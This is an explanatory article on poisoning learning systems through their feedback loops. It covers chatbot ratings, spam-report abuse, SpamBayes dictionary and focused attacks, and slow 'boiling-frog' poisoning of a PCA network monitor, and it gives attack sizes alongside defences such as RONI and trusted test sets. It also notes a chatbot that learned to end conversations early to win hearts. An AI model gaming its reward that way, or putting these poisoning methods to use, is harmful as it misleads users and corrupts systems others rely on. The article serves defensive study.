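# Feedback-loop poisoning: how user ratings and user content can steer a learning system

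## How a system learns from its users, and who can write to it

Feedback-loop poisoning is an attack on systems that keep learning from their users. A spam filter learns from mail that its users mark as junk, and a chatbot may learn from the thumbs-up button under its answers. Each has a feedback loop in which users react to the system's outputs and those reactions train the next version. These loops are useful to operators because users run into failures that no tester thought of and report them for free. But they also let a stranger with an account make small changes to a system that everybody else relies on.

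The first known poisoning attack, in 2006, targeted software that learned to recognise computer worms, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to the field's terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025). Vassilev and colleagues consider such attacks hard to carry out in the real world because the attacker needs some control over training. But all the real incidents they describe hit systems that kept updating on new material from outside, so the operators had in effect already given outsiders some of that control.

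### One training cycle

A training cycle is one round of collecting data, updating the system and releasing the new version. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, runs a very short cycle for Tab, a model that predicts a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, by Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, describes the process. The model shows a suggestion, and the programmer either accepts it with the Tab key or doesn't. Cursor logs the outcome and turns it into a reward, a number used in training to score the model's output. In a simplified version of the scheme, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), which simplifies to p − 0.25, so the model does best by showing a suggestion only when that chance is above 25%. Training then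 makes the well-rewarded choices more likely. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to roll out a version and collect the data for the next step.

Cursor's cycle for Composer, its coding agent, takes about five hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a step that matters a good deal for security, in which the company tests the updated model before release to see whether it has become worse.

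Before a system learns from logged user reactions, someone has to decide which reactions count and how much. Meta's chatbot lets users put a heart on a message, and only about 0.1% of messages get one. For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues built a training set of a million examples in which 10% had hearts. This gave each heart roughly a hundred times more weight, relative to a message without one, than it would have had in the raw traffic. That is a sensible way to treat a rare signal, but it gives dishonest hearts the same boost. The team also tried filtering out cases where users had withheld hearts from proper refusals. The filter helped only marginally, so they left most of the data unfiltered, including adversarial examples, and relied on a separate safety reward to keep the model safe.

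The last stage is testing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the checks on a ChatGPT update: standard test questions, hands-on trials by experts, safety evaluations, and then an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and habits with everyone else's. The standard questions can serve as a trusted test set, meaning examples that the operator has chosen and labelled and that a new version must handle correctly before release. The A/B test instead depends on how users rate and use the new version. If thumbs-up clicks both train the model and help decide whether it is released, a large enough group of dishonest users could in principle influence both the training and the release decision.

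### What users supply

It helps to think of a training example as a small form with several fields, and to ask who fills in each one.

| Kind of input | Example | What the user controls | What the operator controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit rating | Thumbs up, heart, stars | The rating, and with a chatbot the prompt | The buttons on offer, the weight of a click, the model that writes the response |
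| Report | Marking mail as spam or "not spam" | Which item to report, and as what | How many reports trigger a change, and whether anyone reviews them |
| Implicit signal | Accepting an edit, sending an annoyed follow-up | The behaviour itself | Which behaviours count, and the rule that turns them into a number |
| Written content | Emails, prompts, code, posts | The words | Which texts enter training, and often their labels |

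The operator designs the feedback form. *Constraining Participation* (2024), a study of feedback features in chat interfaces, notes that every user of a given chatbot gets the same thumbs and checkboxes, whatever their circumstances. A chatbot user also can't write the text that gets rated. In the formal setup of *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025), the user picks the prompt and the rating, but the response always comes from the model. The user can still influence the response a lot through the prompt. In spam filtering, the sender writes the whole body of the message, and the recipient's side supplies the label.

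According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down may send the entire conversation to training, even if the user has otherwise opted out. Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a similar rule: the company stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it after removing the link to the user's ID. Removing the link is good for privacy, but it may complicate the use of per-user caps, which defend against poisoning by limiting how many examples or how much weight one account can contribute. Unless some other identifier survives, Anthropic would have to apply any such cap before removing the link.

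Implicit signals need more interpretation. If somebody asks a chatbot to label the y-axis of a plot, the first plot presumably lacked a label. Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, went through 109 real conversations turn by turn and found such feedback in more than half of users' later messages. Because millions of conversations are too many to read by hand, they had a language model sort each message into one of six categories (praise, four sorts of complaint, or no feedback). It agreed with the human labels 49% of the time. An operator who trains on follow-up messages is therefore training partly on the mistakes of the model that classifies them.

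GitHub gives an unusually full list of what it may take from users of Copilot, its coding assistant, from 24 April 2026: prompts, code around the cursor, comments, file names, suggestions that the user accepted or changed, and thumbs ratings. Individual users can opt out, and business customers are excluded altogether. *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) adds that GitHub does not train on private code merely stored on its servers. OpenAI also excludes business customers by default. These are reasonable promises to paying companies, but they leave consumer accounts, some of them free, as the default source of training data. Most of the people behind these accounts are honest, but many of the accounts are untrusted sources, meaning that their contributions reach the training data without the operator having grounds to believe they are honest.

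### What counts as poisoning

Poisoning means deliberately supplying training material to change what a system learns. The definition includes both intent and the route through training because without them the word would cover every problem with user data.

Random noise, unlike poisoning, is unintentional. People hit the wrong button, or rate an answer while annoyed about something else. Cursor's engineers call the signal behind Composer noisy and say they need large batches of data to see progress. More data helps with random noise because errors in different directions tend to cancel out, but poisoned data pushes the system in one direction, so collecting more of it makes things worse.

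Even without an attacker, honest feedback can reward the wrong thing. Users of Meta's chatbot tended to leave a heart as they said goodbye, so messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to have one. This made hearts a poor measure of what Meta wanted. When Han and colleagues trained a model with a heavy weight on hearts, the share of its messages containing "bye" rose from 0.72% to 2.8%, and it sometimes ended conversations before the user had finished.

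A malicious prompt is also a deliberate attack, but it does not change the model. Someone who gets a chatbot to ignore its rules affects only that conversation. Text planted on a web page can reach more people if the chatbot uses retrieval, which means looking up outside text when a question comes in. This doesn't change the model either, and the effect ends when the page is taken down.

These distinctions are less clear in practice. Liu and colleagues found that many of the prompts that had earned praise in one of their two datasets were jailbreaks, or attempts to get a model to break its safety rules. The users were praising the model to coax it further in that conversation and probably weren't thinking about future versions, so this isn't poisoning by the definition above. But an operator who trained on the praise would still be teaching the next model to comply, and couldn't tell from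 the log whether users had intended that.

### What an attacker wants, and what it takes

*Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, 2008) classifies attacks on a learning filter by two distinctions that still fit most of the later cases. The first is whether the attacker wants to get bad items through or to have good items blocked. The second is whether the attacker targets one particular kind of message or everything. An attacker can gain from blocking good mail, as in the paper's example of a contractor who wants to keep a customer from seeing rival bids. Even indiscriminate blocking can help a spammer, because a user who loses enough real mail will switch the filter off, which lets the spam through.

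The breadth of the attack matters more to the defender. Poisoning that degrades everything usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures, as Vassilev and colleagues point out, while poisoning aimed at a few items is notoriously hard to defend against. A trusted test set is also better at catching broad damage. It will show that a chatbot has become worse at arithmetic, but it will miss a falsehood the chatbot has learned about one small company unless someone included a question about that company.

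Accounts are an attacker's most obvious resource. Where each account gets one vote, an attacker can open many fake accounts, called Sybil accounts, and make them look like independent users. A per-user cap forces the attacker to use multiple accounts, so the protection it gives depends on how hard it is to open another one. A coordinated campaign of real people can have the same effect.

Every training cycle gives an attacker another chance to poison the system. Cursor runs several cycles a day, and ChatGPT's GPT-4o model had five major updates in its first year. An attacker can also spread the poison over many cycles so that no single change looks abnormal.

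Attackers differ most in how much they know about the system. Researchers often assume the attacker knows everything, including the training data and the algorithm, to find the worst case. Nelson and colleagues consider attackers who know the exact email they want blocked and others who know only what language the victim reads. A real attacker on a feedback loop will usually know little, but can try out the resulting system like anyone else once the operator releases it.

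### Ten fake fives

Suppose a hundred honest people rate a film from one to five. Ten give it a 1, twenty a 2, forty a 3, twenty a 4 and ten a 5, for a mean of 3.0. An attacker then adds ten fake fives. This raises the total from 300 to 350 and the count from 100 to 110, so the mean rises to 3.18. On a site that ranks films by their mean, and where most films have similar means, that could move the film up many places.

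The median (the middle rating when all of them are sorted) is still 3. It stays there until the fortieth fake, by which point the mean has reached 3.57. This is the idea behind robust averaging, which combines numbers so that a minority of bad ones can't move the result very far.

The median is steady here because there are forty honest threes in the middle. A film that people either love or hate might instead have fifty ones and fifty fives. Its mean would also be 3, as would its median, which is halfway between the two middle ratings. One fake five would then raise the median to 5 but the mean only to 3.02.

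Another standard remedy is the trimmed mean, which discards the top and bottom tenth of the ratings before averaging. For the first film, with its ten fake fives, the trimmed mean is 3.22, slightly worse than the plain mean. Trimming is good at removing absurd values, but a five is not absurd here, since ten honest people also gave one. Trimming removes only eleven of the twenty fives, while it removes every honest rating of 1.

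These ideas have the same problem in model training. Some methods ignore the examples that a model fits worst, assuming they are poisoned, but this can discard honest examples of something new and may miss carefully made poison. In federated learning, where many devices send proposed updates to a shared model, operators can use robust rules to exclude suspicious updates. Vassilev and colleagues report that determined attackers get past such rules by keeping their malicious updates within the limits. Any method that relies on an honest majority also needs most accounts, not just most people, to be honest, and attackers can use fake accounts to outnumber the honest ones.

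### How ratings change a language model

A language model assigns a probability to every possible response to a prompt and then, in effect, samples one. Preference tuning adjusts the model so that responses people rated well become more likely and those they rated badly become less likely. Companies do this in two main ways.

The first puts a second model between the users' ratings and the chatbot. Han and colleagues trained a reward model to estimate, from up to ten turns of conversation, the chance that the latest response would get a heart. The chatbot then wrote four candidate responses to each prompt, the reward model scored them, and the team trained the chatbot towards the highest-scoring one, with a penalty for moving too far from the original chatbot. A user's heart therefore affects how the reward model scores responses to prompts that user never saw.

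The second way trains on the ratings directly. Hillel and colleagues used two methods of this kind, and both start from the same quantity:

r = log(probability of the response under the new model ÷ its probability under the original model)

If training has doubled a response's probability, r is log 2, or about 0.69. If nothing has changed, r is 0. One method, KTO, needs only single ratings, with f = +1 for a thumbs-up and f = −1 for a thumbs-down. It tries to make this loss small:

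loss = 1 − σ(f × β × (r − z))

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, β sets how sharply the loss responds to a change in r, and z measures how far the model has drifted overall. At the start, r and z are both 0 and the loss is 0.5. For a response with a thumbs-up, the loss falls as r rises above z, so training makes that response more probable. A thumbs-down flips the sign, so training makes the response less probable. The other method, DPO, uses pairs of responses in which a user preferred one to the other, and raises r for the preferred response relative to the other.

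Neither formula includes a term for whether the response is true. The rating also applies to the whole response, so tuning reinforces a false sentence in a helpful paragraph as much as the rest. Tuning changes the model's weights, the numbers it uses to respond to every user, so the effect outlasts the conversation that produced it.

The median doesn't help much here either. The film had a hundred honest ratings to counter the fake ones, but people ask chatbots about many different things, and most prompts never get a second rating. If a subject is so obscure that no honest user has asked about it, all the ratings come from the attacker, who can set the median to any value.

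## Spam filters: poisoned training mail and false "not spam" reports

An attacker can reach a spam filter's training data in two ways: by sending mail that the filter will learn from, or by controlling accounts that report what is and isn't spam. For years, companies that sold word-counting filters tended to say that sending mail couldn't do any harm, while their competitors said it could, as Graham-Cumming noted in *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006). He also tried a new attack, which flooded a filter with spam containing one made-up word per message to dilute the evidence against ordinary spam words. The attack needed 341,700 extra messages to get 101 pieces of spam through, and he concluded that poisoning was "real, but either impractical or defeatable".

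Two years later, Nelson and colleagues made a filter useless with only 101 messages by getting it to block legitimate mail, which is much easier than getting spam through. Graham-Cumming's review had included a hint of this, a 2004 experiment in which researchers trained a filter on spam with common English words added. The share of blocked mail that really was spam fell from 84% to 67%.

### How SpamBayes scores a word

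Nelson and colleagues attacked SpamBayes, a filter with more than 700,000 downloads at the time. SpamBayes learns from mail that users have sorted into spam and legitimate messages, and gives each word a score between 0 and 1:

P(w) = N_H × N_S(w) ÷ (N_H × N_S(w) + N_S × N_H(w))

Here N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training mail, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of each that contain the word w. A score near 1 is evidence of spam, and one near 0 is evidence of legitimate mail.

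Suppose the filter has learned from 5,000 spam and 5,000 legitimate messages, and the word "timesheet" appears in 5 of the spam messages and 50 of the legitimate ones. The word's score is 5,000 × 5 ÷ (5,000 × 5 + 5,000 × 50), or about 0.09, which counts strongly in a message's favour. Then 101 attack messages containing "timesheet" arrive, and the filter learns them as spam. Of the 5,101 spam messages, 106 now contain the word, so its score rises to 5,000 × 106 ÷ (5,000 × 106 + 5,101 × 50), or about 0.68, which counts against a message.

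The attack has much less effect on common words. If a word appears in 1,000 messages of each kind, the same 101 messages move its score only from 0.50 to 0.52. But most words in anyone's mail are fairly rare, including the names and jargon that make a message recognisable as legitimate.

SpamBayes also has a safeguard against jumping to conclusions about rare words. It blends P(w) with a default score x:

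f(w) = s ÷ (s + N(w)) × x + N(w) ÷ (s + N(w)) × P(w)

N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the word, and s sets how much weight the default score, x, gets. The default helps when a word has appeared in only one or two messages, but not when it has appeared in a hundred attack messages. With x = 0.5 and s = 1, a word the filter has never seen scores 0.5, but after 101 attack messages it scores more than 0.99.

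To judge a message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 words whose scores are furthest from 0.5 and combines those scores into a number between 0 and 1 using Fisher's method, a standard way to pool the results of independent statistical tests. By default, the filter treats a message as legitimate up to 0.15, as spam above 0.9, and as "unsure" in between. A message judged on ten words like "timesheet" would score almost 0 before the attack and just under 0.85 afterwards, so the filter would label it "unsure". Nelson and colleagues consider this nearly as bad as blocking the message, because the user either misses it or has to sort through the "unsure" mail by hand.

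### Blocking all mail, or one message

Nelson and colleagues imagined an organisation that retrains SpamBayes regularly, perhaps every week, on all the mail its staff receive. They let the attacker write the body of an email but not its headers, the lines that record where a message came from. They also assumed that the filter would always learn the attack mail as spam. The attack works without false labels because the messages really are spam, so a careful user who marks them as spam helps the attacker.

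In the dictionary attack, the attacker wants to block as much legitimate mail as possible. One word's score doesn't affect another's, so adding a word to the attack message never weakens the attack. The ideal message would contain every word the victim might receive, and a dictionary is a practical substitute. Nelson and colleagues tried an English dictionary with 98,568 words and a list of the 90,000 most frequent words in posts from Usenet, an old network of discussion groups. They trained the filter on 10,000 messages, half of them spam, from a public collection built around the emails of the energy company Enron, and tested it on messages kept out of training.

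Attack messages built from the Usenet list made the filter misclassify 36% of legitimate messages when they made up 1% of the training mail (101 messages). The ordinary dictionary did less damage because it lacked the slang and common misspellings found in real emails. Nelson and colleagues still judged that, with either list, this many attack messages would leave most users with no benefit from the filter.

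The 1% figure makes the attack look smaller than it is, as Nelson and colleagues acknowledge, because each attack message is very long. At 2% of the messages, the Usenet attack contained about 6.4 times as many words as the entire clean dataset, and the dictionary version contained 7 times as many. At 1%, the ratio would be about half that, still more than three to one. A filter that limited the number of words it learned from any one message would make this attack much harder, and so would an administrator who noticed such long emails.

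In the subtler focused attack, the attacker wants to block one email that the victim is expecting, such as a rival's bid for a contract, and fills the attack messages with words that the email is likely to contain. Nelson and colleagues tested this on a clean inbox of 5,000 messages, with 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails as targets. They simulated an attacker who sends 300 messages and guesses each word of the target with a given probability. When the attacker guessed 30% of the words, the attack changed how the filter classified 60% of the targets. A well-informed attacker could keep the target out of the inbox 90% of the time. An attacker who sent only 100 messages and guessed half of the words did so 32% of the time.

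Partial guesses work because the formula sharply raises the scores of words in the attack messages but only slightly lowers the scores of words the attacker failed to guess. The percentages are rough because they come from only twenty targets, but the attack clearly doesn't require a copy of the email. Business emails often follow a template, which makes guessing easier.

### Testing each message before learning from it

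Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI, in which the operator measures how much damage a new message would do before the filter learns from it. The operator randomly draws a training set of 20 messages and a separate test set of 50. The operator then trains the filter once with the new message and once without it, and counts how many more mistakes the filter makes on the test set when the message is included. The operator repeats this for a total of five random draws and averages the results. If the message does too much harm, the operator leaves it out of the filter's training.

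A single attack message has a far larger effect among 20 training messages than among 10,000. In the earlier example with 10,000 messages, it would move the score of "timesheet" only from 0.09 to 0.11, which is too little to notice.

In a preliminary test, RONI caught every dictionary attack message without wrongly rejecting any others. Training on any one of the attack messages reduced the number of legitimate messages the filter recognised correctly by at least 6.8 on average, out of roughly 25 in the test set. The reduction was never more than 4.4 for any of the 120 ordinary spam messages, so any cut-off between the two numbers separated the two groups. The gap might be narrower if an attacker knew about the defence and sent shorter messages, but Nelson and colleagues didn't test this.

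RONI failed against the focused attack because it can only measure harm to the mail in its test set, and the target of a focused attack is an email that hasn't arrived yet. An attack message full of a rival bidder's product names does no harm to 50 old emails that never mention those products. The operator could add a sample bid to the test set, but would first have to guess the attacker's target.

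A second defence adjusted the filter's cut-offs instead of its training mail. Dictionary attacks raise the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so the operator can raise the cut-offs to match. In Nelson and colleagues' test, this stopped the filter from ever calling legitimate mail spam. But even when attack mail made up only 1% of the inbox, the filter put almost all of the real spam in the "unsure" group, so it saved users little work.

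### False "not spam" reports

Attacking SpamBayes required cleverly written emails. Large webmail services also learn from users' clicks on the "spam" and "not spam" buttons, and a spammer who controls accounts on the service can click them too. Some legitimate companies have also considered this tactic. *Beware the TINS Army* (laura, 2010), written by an email consultant, describes a client that wanted to fix its delivery problems by organising mass "this is not spam" clicks.

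In June 2010 Microsoft sued Boris Mizhen and others over spam sent to users of Hotmail, its webmail service. Microsoft's account of the lawsuit, *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams* (Scarrow, 2010), alleges that the defendants opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark the group's spam as legitimate. MediaPost's *Microsoft Sues Alleged Spammer For Circumventing Filters* adds that the group allegedly used these accounts to move up to 200,000 messages a day from junk folders to inboxes. An associate then cited the resulting statistics to Microsoft as proof that people wanted the mail, and Microsoft believed this and unblocked it.

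If this is what happened, the false reports worked partly by fooling Microsoft's staff. The defendants had also allegedly joined two Microsoft programmes under false pretences, which gave them detailed data on how Hotmail was treating their mail. Claburn's *Microsoft Sues Hotmail Spammer Again* (2010) reports that one defendant allegedly supplied fake accounts for as little as $15 per thousand.

Spammers can also submit false "not spam" reports from real people's accounts. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, studied four months of votes at a large webmail provider and found spammers using bots to vote "not spam" from hijacked accounts. The votes caused the filter to mislabel spam as legitimate, which delayed the provider's blocking of the spammers' servers. Existing methods for finding bots couldn't detect the practice. The researchers grouped accounts by how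 they voted and identified 1.1 million potentially compromised accounts, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. Their method was nearly ten times as effective as the clustering methods then used to find bots that sent spam.

*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by a Google researcher, reported that some of the most advanced spam groups regularly tried to throw off Gmail's filter by reporting huge amounts of spam as "not spam". Google saw at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

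Bursztein doesn't disclose whether any of the four attempts succeeded, even briefly, how many accounts and false reports were involved, what share of Gmail's training data the reports made up, or how Google noticed them. The episode is good evidence that spammers thought the reports were worth faking, but it doesn't show how much poisoned data a filter of Gmail's size can withstand. Gmail also combined a large linear classifier with a deep-learning one, a sender-reputation system and some secret techniques, so shifting one classifier wouldn't necessarily have let the spam in.

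### Google's countermeasures

Bursztein recommends three safeguards for builders of such systems, but doesn't give details of how Gmail applies them. One is to prevent a small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data. The operator can cap how much each user contributes, or give each further report from the same account less weight.

If a spammer has 1,000 accounts and each reports 500 messages as "not spam", the filter receives 500,000 false reports. A cap of ten reports per account reduces that to 10,000. Another option is to count an account's second report half as much as its first, its third a third as much, and so on. The 500 reports from one account then count as about 6.8, and those from all 1,000 accounts as about 6,800. An honest user who reports two messages loses nothing under the cap and the weight of half a report under the second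 rule.

But if the Hotmail defendants had spread their 200,000 daily reports evenly over one million accounts, each account would have made one report every five days. An honest person could plausibly report at that rate, so no sensible cap would have stopped them.

Bursztein also advises comparing each newly trained classifier with the previous one before relying on it. The operator can run both on the same live traffic while acting only on the old one's verdicts (a dark launch), run an A/B test, or replay old mail through the new version. If the new classifier suddenly accepts a large family of messages that the old one blocked, the operator can find out why before users see them. But a spam filter is supposed to change as spam changes, so a difference between versions isn't proof of an attack.

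The remaining safeguard is a trusted test set, which Bursztein calls a golden dataset. It should contain both attacks and normal content. Unlike ordinary test data sampled from incoming mail, it doesn't depend on labels that an attacker may have supplied.

An experiment at the security company Kaspersky gives some idea of how well these checks work. Securelist's *How and why do we attack our own Anti-Spam?* describes how the company's researchers, acting as an attacker trying to disrupt a rival company's legitimate email, poisoned a copy of the training data for DeepQuarantine, a neural network that holds back suspicious mail for a second look. The attack succeeded, but the standard measures of quality hardly changed. One likely reason is that the researchers poisoned the test data in the same proportion as the training data, so a model that quarantined the rival's mail would look correct.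 The proportions would also match in practice if both sets of data came from the same stream of mail.

Comparing the old and new versions on the same quality measures didn't reveal the attack either. Standard statistical tests flagged differences even between two clean models when samples were large, and often found nothing when samples were small and might not include any of the rival's mail. So the researchers designed their own test, which compared the pattern of scores each version gave to legitimate mail. It caught most of the attacks but missed one designed to take effect later. The researchers also doubted that a fixed test set would stay useful for long, since the mix of real mail keeps changing.

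A trusted test set would have to include enough mail from the company under attack to catch an attack like Kaspersky's. A service with a very large number of senders would have to choose a lot of mail and keep it up to date.

### Reporting a competitor's mail as spam

False reports can also hurt legitimate senders, and this may take fewer accounts. Bursztein calls this feedback weaponization and gives an example from outside email. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings to lower the CNN app's rating in Google's and Apple's app stores. Bursztein also shows a black-market post about how to "use Google" to take out a competitor. People also weaponize feedback for revenge or to cover their tracks.

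Bursztein's main advice is that reports should not directly trigger punishment. Operators should first assess whether the reports are authentic and combine them with other evidence. They should also be slow to blame whoever appears to benefit from fake activity, because Google has seen attackers boost innocent people's content in the hope that Google would penalise those people.

A spam filter can assess reports by tracking who makes them. Cloudmark, whose spam filtering grew out of an open-source project from 1998, scores people who report spam on their past accuracy. This lets it act on the first few reports of a new spam campaign if they come from people with a good record. A new account has no record, so an attacker has to spend time building a good one or hijack an account that already has one.

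Even a few spam reports can affect a sender's delivery to Gmail. According to Google's current *Email sender guidelines FAQ*, anyone who sends about 5,000 or more messages a day to personal Gmail accounts should keep the rate of spam reports below 0.1% (five reports per 5,000 messages) and never let it reach 0.3% (fifteen reports). Above 0.1%, delivery gets worse as the rate rises. A sender above 0.3% can't get Google's help with delivery problems until the rate has stayed below that level for seven days in a row.

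In theory, a competitor could subscribe fifteen accounts to a small company's newsletter and report every issue as spam. Google doesn't explain in its FAQ how it treats suspicious reports, so it's unclear whether this would work. Since November 2025, Google has been stricter in general with senders that break its requirements, and may reject their messages temporarily or permanently.

User reports have also become a political issue in the United States. In August 2025 Andrew Ferguson, the chair of the Federal Trade Commission, wrote to Google's parent company about reports that Gmail blocked Republican mail while letting similar Democratic mail through. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2025), Google replied that its filters treat all senders alike and look at signals such as whether people mark an email as spam and whether an advertising agency sends a lot of mail that people often mark as spam.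 Ferguson's complaint was about bias at Google, not false reports. But a filter that learns from such signals could treat two parties differently simply because their recipients behave differently, and an organised campaign of false reports could have the same effect.

A year later Google announced a programme for verified political senders, which began on 8 September 2026. Candidates, parties and political committees must register with an election authority and pass identity and background checks, as Greenwood reported in *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters* (2026). NGP VAN, which makes campaign software, disputes that the programme is a bypass and tells customers that it doesn't guarantee inbox delivery. A critic quoted by The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) called the programme a gift to bad actors in political fundraising. Spam Resource (2026), an email industry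 blog, considers the requirements reasonable but worries that Google may not enforce them strictly.

Verified senders must keep their average spam report rate below 0.3% over 14 days, which gives them some protection against a sudden burst of false reports. If 1% of recipients report a campaign's mail on one day and 0.1% report it on each of the other 13, the average is about 0.16%, well within the limit. Google's general rule for bulk senders applies to each day's rate, so the same burst would violate it.

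A patient attacker could still push a sender over the limit. A campaign that sends 100,000 messages a day would reach it with 4,200 spam reports over two weeks. At an honest report rate of 0.1%, real recipients would supply 1,400 of those. The attacker would need to add the other 2,800, or 200 a day, assuming Google counted them all. The identity checks apply to the campaign, so they don't stop anyone with a Gmail account from signing up for its mail and reporting it as spam.

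## A network monitor retrained weekly: poisoning in small steps

Slow poisoning, which spreads poison over many training cycles, is also called the boiling-frog attack, after the folk tale that a frog won't jump out of water that is heated slowly. Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008), in *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, tested it on software that monitors a large computer network for floods of traffic. The software learns what is normal from the traffic itself, not from user ratings or reports, so anyone who can send traffic can add to its training data.

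### What the monitor learns

A denial-of-service attack floods a target with traffic until the target stops working. The flood has to cross other people's networks on the way, and their operators would like to catch it. Rubinstein and colleagues studied a detector that measures the total traffic on every link of a network every five minutes. They used records from Abilene, an American research network with 12 hubs and 54 links as counted in the study. Each link carries many flows mixed together, so the operator can't directly measure how much traffic goes from, say, Chicago to Los Angeles.

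The detector uses principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the directions in which data varies most. Suppose a network has only two links, A and B, that get busy and quiet at the same times of day. If you plot each measurement as a point, with A's traffic on one axis and B's on the other, the points form a long, thin cloud along a diagonal. PCA finds that diagonal. A point far along it is just a busy hour, but a point well off it means that traffic rose on one link but not the other, which is suspicious.

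With 54 links the plot has 54 dimensions, but four directions capture most of the variation. The detector splits each new measurement x into a part that lies along those four directions and a leftover, and raises an alarm if the leftover is too large:

‖(x − c) − P(x − c)‖² > Q

Here c is the average measurement, P picks out the part along the four directions, and Q is the alarm threshold.

An attacker can get a flood past this detector by tilting the directions it has learned. In the two-link example, suppose a flood adds 10 units to link B alone. The diagonal is 45° from B's axis, so the leftover is 10 × sin 45°, or about 7.1. If the attacker has already tilted the learned direction so that it is 20° from that axis, the same flood leaves 10 × sin 20°, or about 3.4. A detector that raises the alarm at 5 would catch the flood before the tilt but miss it afterwards.

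### Adding traffic a little at a time

The attacker in the study controls one point where traffic enters the network, and spends a week sending junk traffic, or chaff, along the route of the planned flood. Since PCA follows whatever varies most, good chaff varies a lot. The more effective of the two methods that Rubinstein and colleagues tried adds chaff only when the entry link is busier than average:

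chaff = (current traffic − average traffic)^θ

The number θ sets the strength of the attack. This makes the peaks higher without adding much traffic overall.

On clean data, the detector missed 4% of simulated floods. Adding 4% to the average traffic on the poisoned links doubled the miss rate, and adding 10% raised it to 24%. Nelson's (2010) thesis, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments*, covers the same work more fully and gives slightly different figures (3.67% on clean data and 28% with 10% added). Attackers did better when they knew more about the network. One who added chaff at random did worse, while a hypothetical attacker who knew the traffic on every link, including future traffic, got 38% of floods through with the same 10% increase.

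In the slow version, the attacker adds more chaff each week. When this made traffic on the poisoned links grow by 5% a week, a flood had a 50% chance of getting through after three weeks. At 15% a week, the chance was above 70% after three weeks, and even at 2% a week it was above 50% after ten.

An attacker working within a single week had to increase traffic by about 18% to reach 50%. Growth of 5% a week for three weeks compounds to about 16%, so a slower attacker adds almost as much traffic, but no week differs from the one before by more than 5%.

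The multi-week results come from simulated traffic. Real Abilene traffic changed so much from week to week that the detector often performed poorly even without an attack. Nelson argues that steady traffic is the best case for this detector, so an attack that works there would probably work on a real network too. That seems reasonable, but it also means the 50% is not a forecast for any particular network.

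### Why last week's model is a poor check

As a precaution, the operator in these experiments runs each week's traffic through the current model before retraining and throws out whatever the model flags. This stops a sudden attack fairly well. But from the second week of a slow attack, the current model has itself learned from chaff, so it treats slightly more chaff as normal. On the three slower schedules, the check removed only about 5% of the chaff each week. On the 15% schedule, it removed much more at first, but after a month it did no better than on the others.

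Suppose an operator uses a simpler rule and rejects any week in which traffic is more than 10% above the week before. Traffic that grows 5% a week always passes, and after 20 weeks it is 2.65 times its original level. If the operator compares each week with the original level instead, the same growth breaks the 10% limit after two weeks.

A fixed baseline also flags legitimate change. If legitimate traffic grows by 1% a week, it breaks the rule in week ten, and the operator has to choose a new baseline. A sensible compromise is to compare over a longer gap, such as 13 weeks, and to renew the baseline only after someone has looked at what changed. Over 13 weeks, growth of 1% a week comes to 14% and growth of 5% a week comes to 89%, which are much easier to tell apart than 1% and 5%. An attacker whose traffic grows as slowly as legitimate traffic would still evade detection, but the attack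 would take a long time.

Bursztein advises comparing each new spam classifier with the previous one, but this check can also miss poisoning done in small steps. That is a good reason to follow his other advice as well and keep a trusted test set, because the operator's labels on those examples stay the same as the model changes.

The problem also affects systems that don't use PCA. Some peer-to-peer programs, including a popular BitTorrent client, estimate the delay between two computers by giving each one a position on a virtual map. Researchers had proposed protecting these maps by discarding reports that look like outliers. In *The Frog-Boiling Attack* (2012), Chan-Tin, Feldman and colleagues defeated those filters with a slow attack that was more disruptive than the attacks the filters were meant to stop. They concluded that outlier detection alone can't secure such a system.

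### The price of moving an average

The amount of poison a slow attack needs depends heavily on how much past data the system keeps. A very simple detector illustrates this. It represents each item as a point, averages all the points it has learned from, and rejects any new point farther than r from that average. The attacker wants to move the average by a distance D so that the detector accepts something it now rejects. The best strategy is to keep submitting points exactly r from the current average, in the direction of the target, because these are the most extreme points the detector will still accept and learn from.

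If the detector starts with n points and remembers everything, the first attack point moves the average by r ÷ (n + 1), the second by r ÷ (n + 2), and so on. Each one counts for less because the pile of data keeps growing. After m attack points the total movement is about

r × ln(1 + m/n)

and setting this equal to D gives

m ≈ n(e^(D/r) − 1).

Now suppose that old data fades, so that the detector always holds n points and each new one displaces an old one of average value. Every attack point then moves the average by the full r ÷ n, and the attacker needs only

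m ≈ nD/r.

With n = 1,000, the two detectors compare as follows:

| Distance to move (D) | Attack points if the detector remembers everything | Attack points if old data fades |
|---|---|---|
| 0.15r | 160 | 150 |
| r | 1,700 | 1,000 |
| 2r | 6,400 | 2,000 |
| 4r | 54,000 | 4,000 |

Nelson and Joseph published the first result in 2006. Kloft and Laskov (2010), in *Online Anomaly Detection under Adversarial Impact*, proved it differently and added the second. They also tried a more sophisticated rule for discarding old points, in which each new point replaces its nearest neighbour, hoping to preserve the variety of the old data. The attacker's progress was still linear, and with high-dimensional data it was almost as fast as before.

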